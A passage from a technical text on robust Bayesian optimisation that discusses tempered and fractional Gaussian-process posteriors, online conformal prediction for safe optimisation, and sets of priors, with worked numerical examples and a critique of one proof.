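It is more common to raise the likelihood itself to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 before combining it with the prior, which gives a tempered or fractional posterior. Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, note that for GP regression with Gaussian noise, this is the same as assuming a noise variance of $\sigma_\eta^2/\alpha$. The same change improved the worst-case rate of GP-UCB, as described in the section on functions of bounded norm.

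Their regret theorem covers a fixed $\alpha$ and a family of acquisition rules that includes expected improvement. The kernel parameters may change from round to round within a fixed range. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the part of the bound that comes from noise, but a term proportional to the norm of $f$ remains. This is the largest norm of $f$ under any kernel in the range, so $f$ must lie in the RKHS of every kernel in the range, including the smoothest.

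In practice, Li and Luo choose $\alpha$ from the data. Their formula compares the errors that the model predicted with the errors that occurred:

$$\hat\alpha_t=\min\left\{1,\;\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{s\le t}\bigl(\sigma_{s-1}^2(x_s)+\hat\sigma_\eta^2\bigr)}{\sum_{s\le t}\bigl(\sigma_{s-1}^2(x_s)+(y_s-\mu_{s-1}(x_s))^2\bigr)}}\right\}.$$

The paper gives no finite-time regret theorem for this version. It proves that $\hat\alpha_t$ tends to 1 if the average squared error of the posterior mean tends to zero, and to a number below 1 if that error tends to a positive constant.

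In the running example with lengthscale 3, a first reading of 5 gives $\hat\alpha=0.20$. The posterior standard deviation at $x=1$ rises from 0.34 to 0.39, and the 95 per cent band runs from about 3.7 to 5.3, so a true value of zero is still far outside it. Tempering can only reverse the reduction in uncertainty that came from the data, so the band never becomes wider than the prior band. With the assumed lengthscale, each reading also still influences predictions too far away.

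The benchmark results are moderately favourable to tempering. Li and Luo compared the tempered and ordinary versions on 61 test problems with very noisy readings. With expected improvement and Gaussian noise, the tempered version had the lower final regret on 39 problems and the ordinary version on 17. Tempering won on more problems in nine of the twelve combinations of noise type and acquisition rule, and tied in one. The results were mixed with heavy-tailed noise.

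Roy, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors*, raise the likelihood to a power $\alpha < 1$ and also divide the prior kernel by $\alpha$. This leaves the posterior mean unchanged and multiplies the posterior variance by $1/\alpha$, so Thompson sampling draws more varied functions and explores more. Instead of assuming that $f$ is a draw from the prior, they treat $f$ as fixed and require the prior to give enough probability to small neighbourhoods of it.

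The algorithm's regret exponent for Matérn kernels is $\tfrac12+\tfrac d{2\nu+d}$, or 0.79 for $\nu=5/2$ in two dimensions. This matches the exponent in the standard GP-UCB bound for functions of bounded norm, but the best possible exponent is 0.64. For a million rounds, the required $1/\alpha$ is about 52, up to constants and logarithms, so the algorithm samples with about seven times the usual standard deviation.

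The proof has a serious gap. One of its lemmas requires

$$\int \exp\bigl\{(1-\alpha)\|g\|_k^2\bigr\}\,\Pi(dg)<\infty,$$

where $\Pi$ is the GP prior. On a continuous domain, draws from the usual priors have infinite RKHS norm, so the integral is infinite. The regret rates may still be true, but they do not follow from the proof as written.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction adjusts a band's width according to past errors instead of deriving it from a model of $f$. The basic version sets the width from quantiles of the prediction errors on a calibration set. It requires the calibration points and the new point to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. An optimiser violates this requirement because it chooses inputs whose upper edge is high. Even when the points are exchangeable, the stated coverage is an average over random draws of all of them,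 so a band with 95 per cent coverage could miss the function at the 5 per cent of inputs around its peak.

Online conformal prediction avoids assuming exchangeability by adjusting to errors as they occur. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) apply it to safe optimisation in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*. Their guarantee limits the share of unsafe trials over $T$ rounds, whatever the shape of the function that determines safety.

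A simplified rule shows how this is possible when each trial reveals exactly whether it was safe. The algorithm keeps a caution level that starts at 0. The level rises by $1-a$ after each unsafe trial and falls by $a$ after each safe one, where $a$ is a target share of unsafe trials. A higher level makes the algorithm use a wider band, and at level 1 or above it tries only inputs the user already knows to be safe. The level therefore rises only from below 1, so it never reaches 2. After $T$ rounds it equals the number of unsafe trials minus $aT$, so there are fewer than $aT+2$ unsafe trials. With $a=0.08$ and 100 rounds, there are fewer than 10 unsafe trials.

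This argument needs a known safe input, reliable feedback about safety and a tolerance for some accidents, but no kernel, norm or slope bound. If the GP band is poor, the algorithm spends more rounds on known inputs, so the user loses performance instead of safety. The limit applies to the average over the rounds of one run, not to any particular trial or to inputs that the algorithm never tries. With noisy feedback, the limit holds with a chosen probability over the noise, and the user must know a bound on how often large noise values occur.

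A guarantee that only a small share of trials will fail may be acceptable when a company screens molecules for side effects, one of the examples Zhang and colleagues give, but it would be useless if the first failure destroyed the machine.

### Sets of priors

A user who cannot choose one prior can compute a posterior for each prior in a set and treat the differences between the posteriors as additional uncertainty. *Imprecise Bayesian Optimization* (Rodemann and Augustin, 2024) applies this idea to the prior mean, which affected convergence more than any other part of the prior in their simulations. Their acquisition rule favours inputs where the posterior means from different priors are far apart. On a problem from graphene production, it converged faster than the standard method.

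For a constant prior mean $m$, the posterior mean is

$$\mu_t(x)=m\Bigl(1-\sum_iw_i(x)\Bigr)+\sum_iw_i(x)\,y_i,$$

with the same weights $w_i(x)$ as before. If $m$ can be anything from −2 to 2, the posterior means at $x$ cover an interval of half-width $2\,|1-\sum_iw_i(x)|$. After one reading at $x=0$, this is 0.80 at $x=1$ for lengthscale 1, but only 0.13 for lengthscale 3. If the reading is 1 and the assumed lengthscale is 3, the 95 per cent bands for all these means together cover 0.15 to 1.73, so they still miss a true value of zero. A set of prior means does little to correct an overlong lengthscale, because the same weights multiply the readings under every prior in the set.

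The set of priors must therefore vary in the component that may be wrong. If it contains both lengthscales, each with a prior mean of zero, the two bands together cover −0.96 to 2.16, which includes zero. This approach assumes that the set contains the correct prior, rather than that one chosen prior is correct. If the target is drawn from any prior in the set, the combined band covers it at least as often as that prior's own band does. As with a single prior, this guarantee is an average over draws and does not hold for every fixed function.
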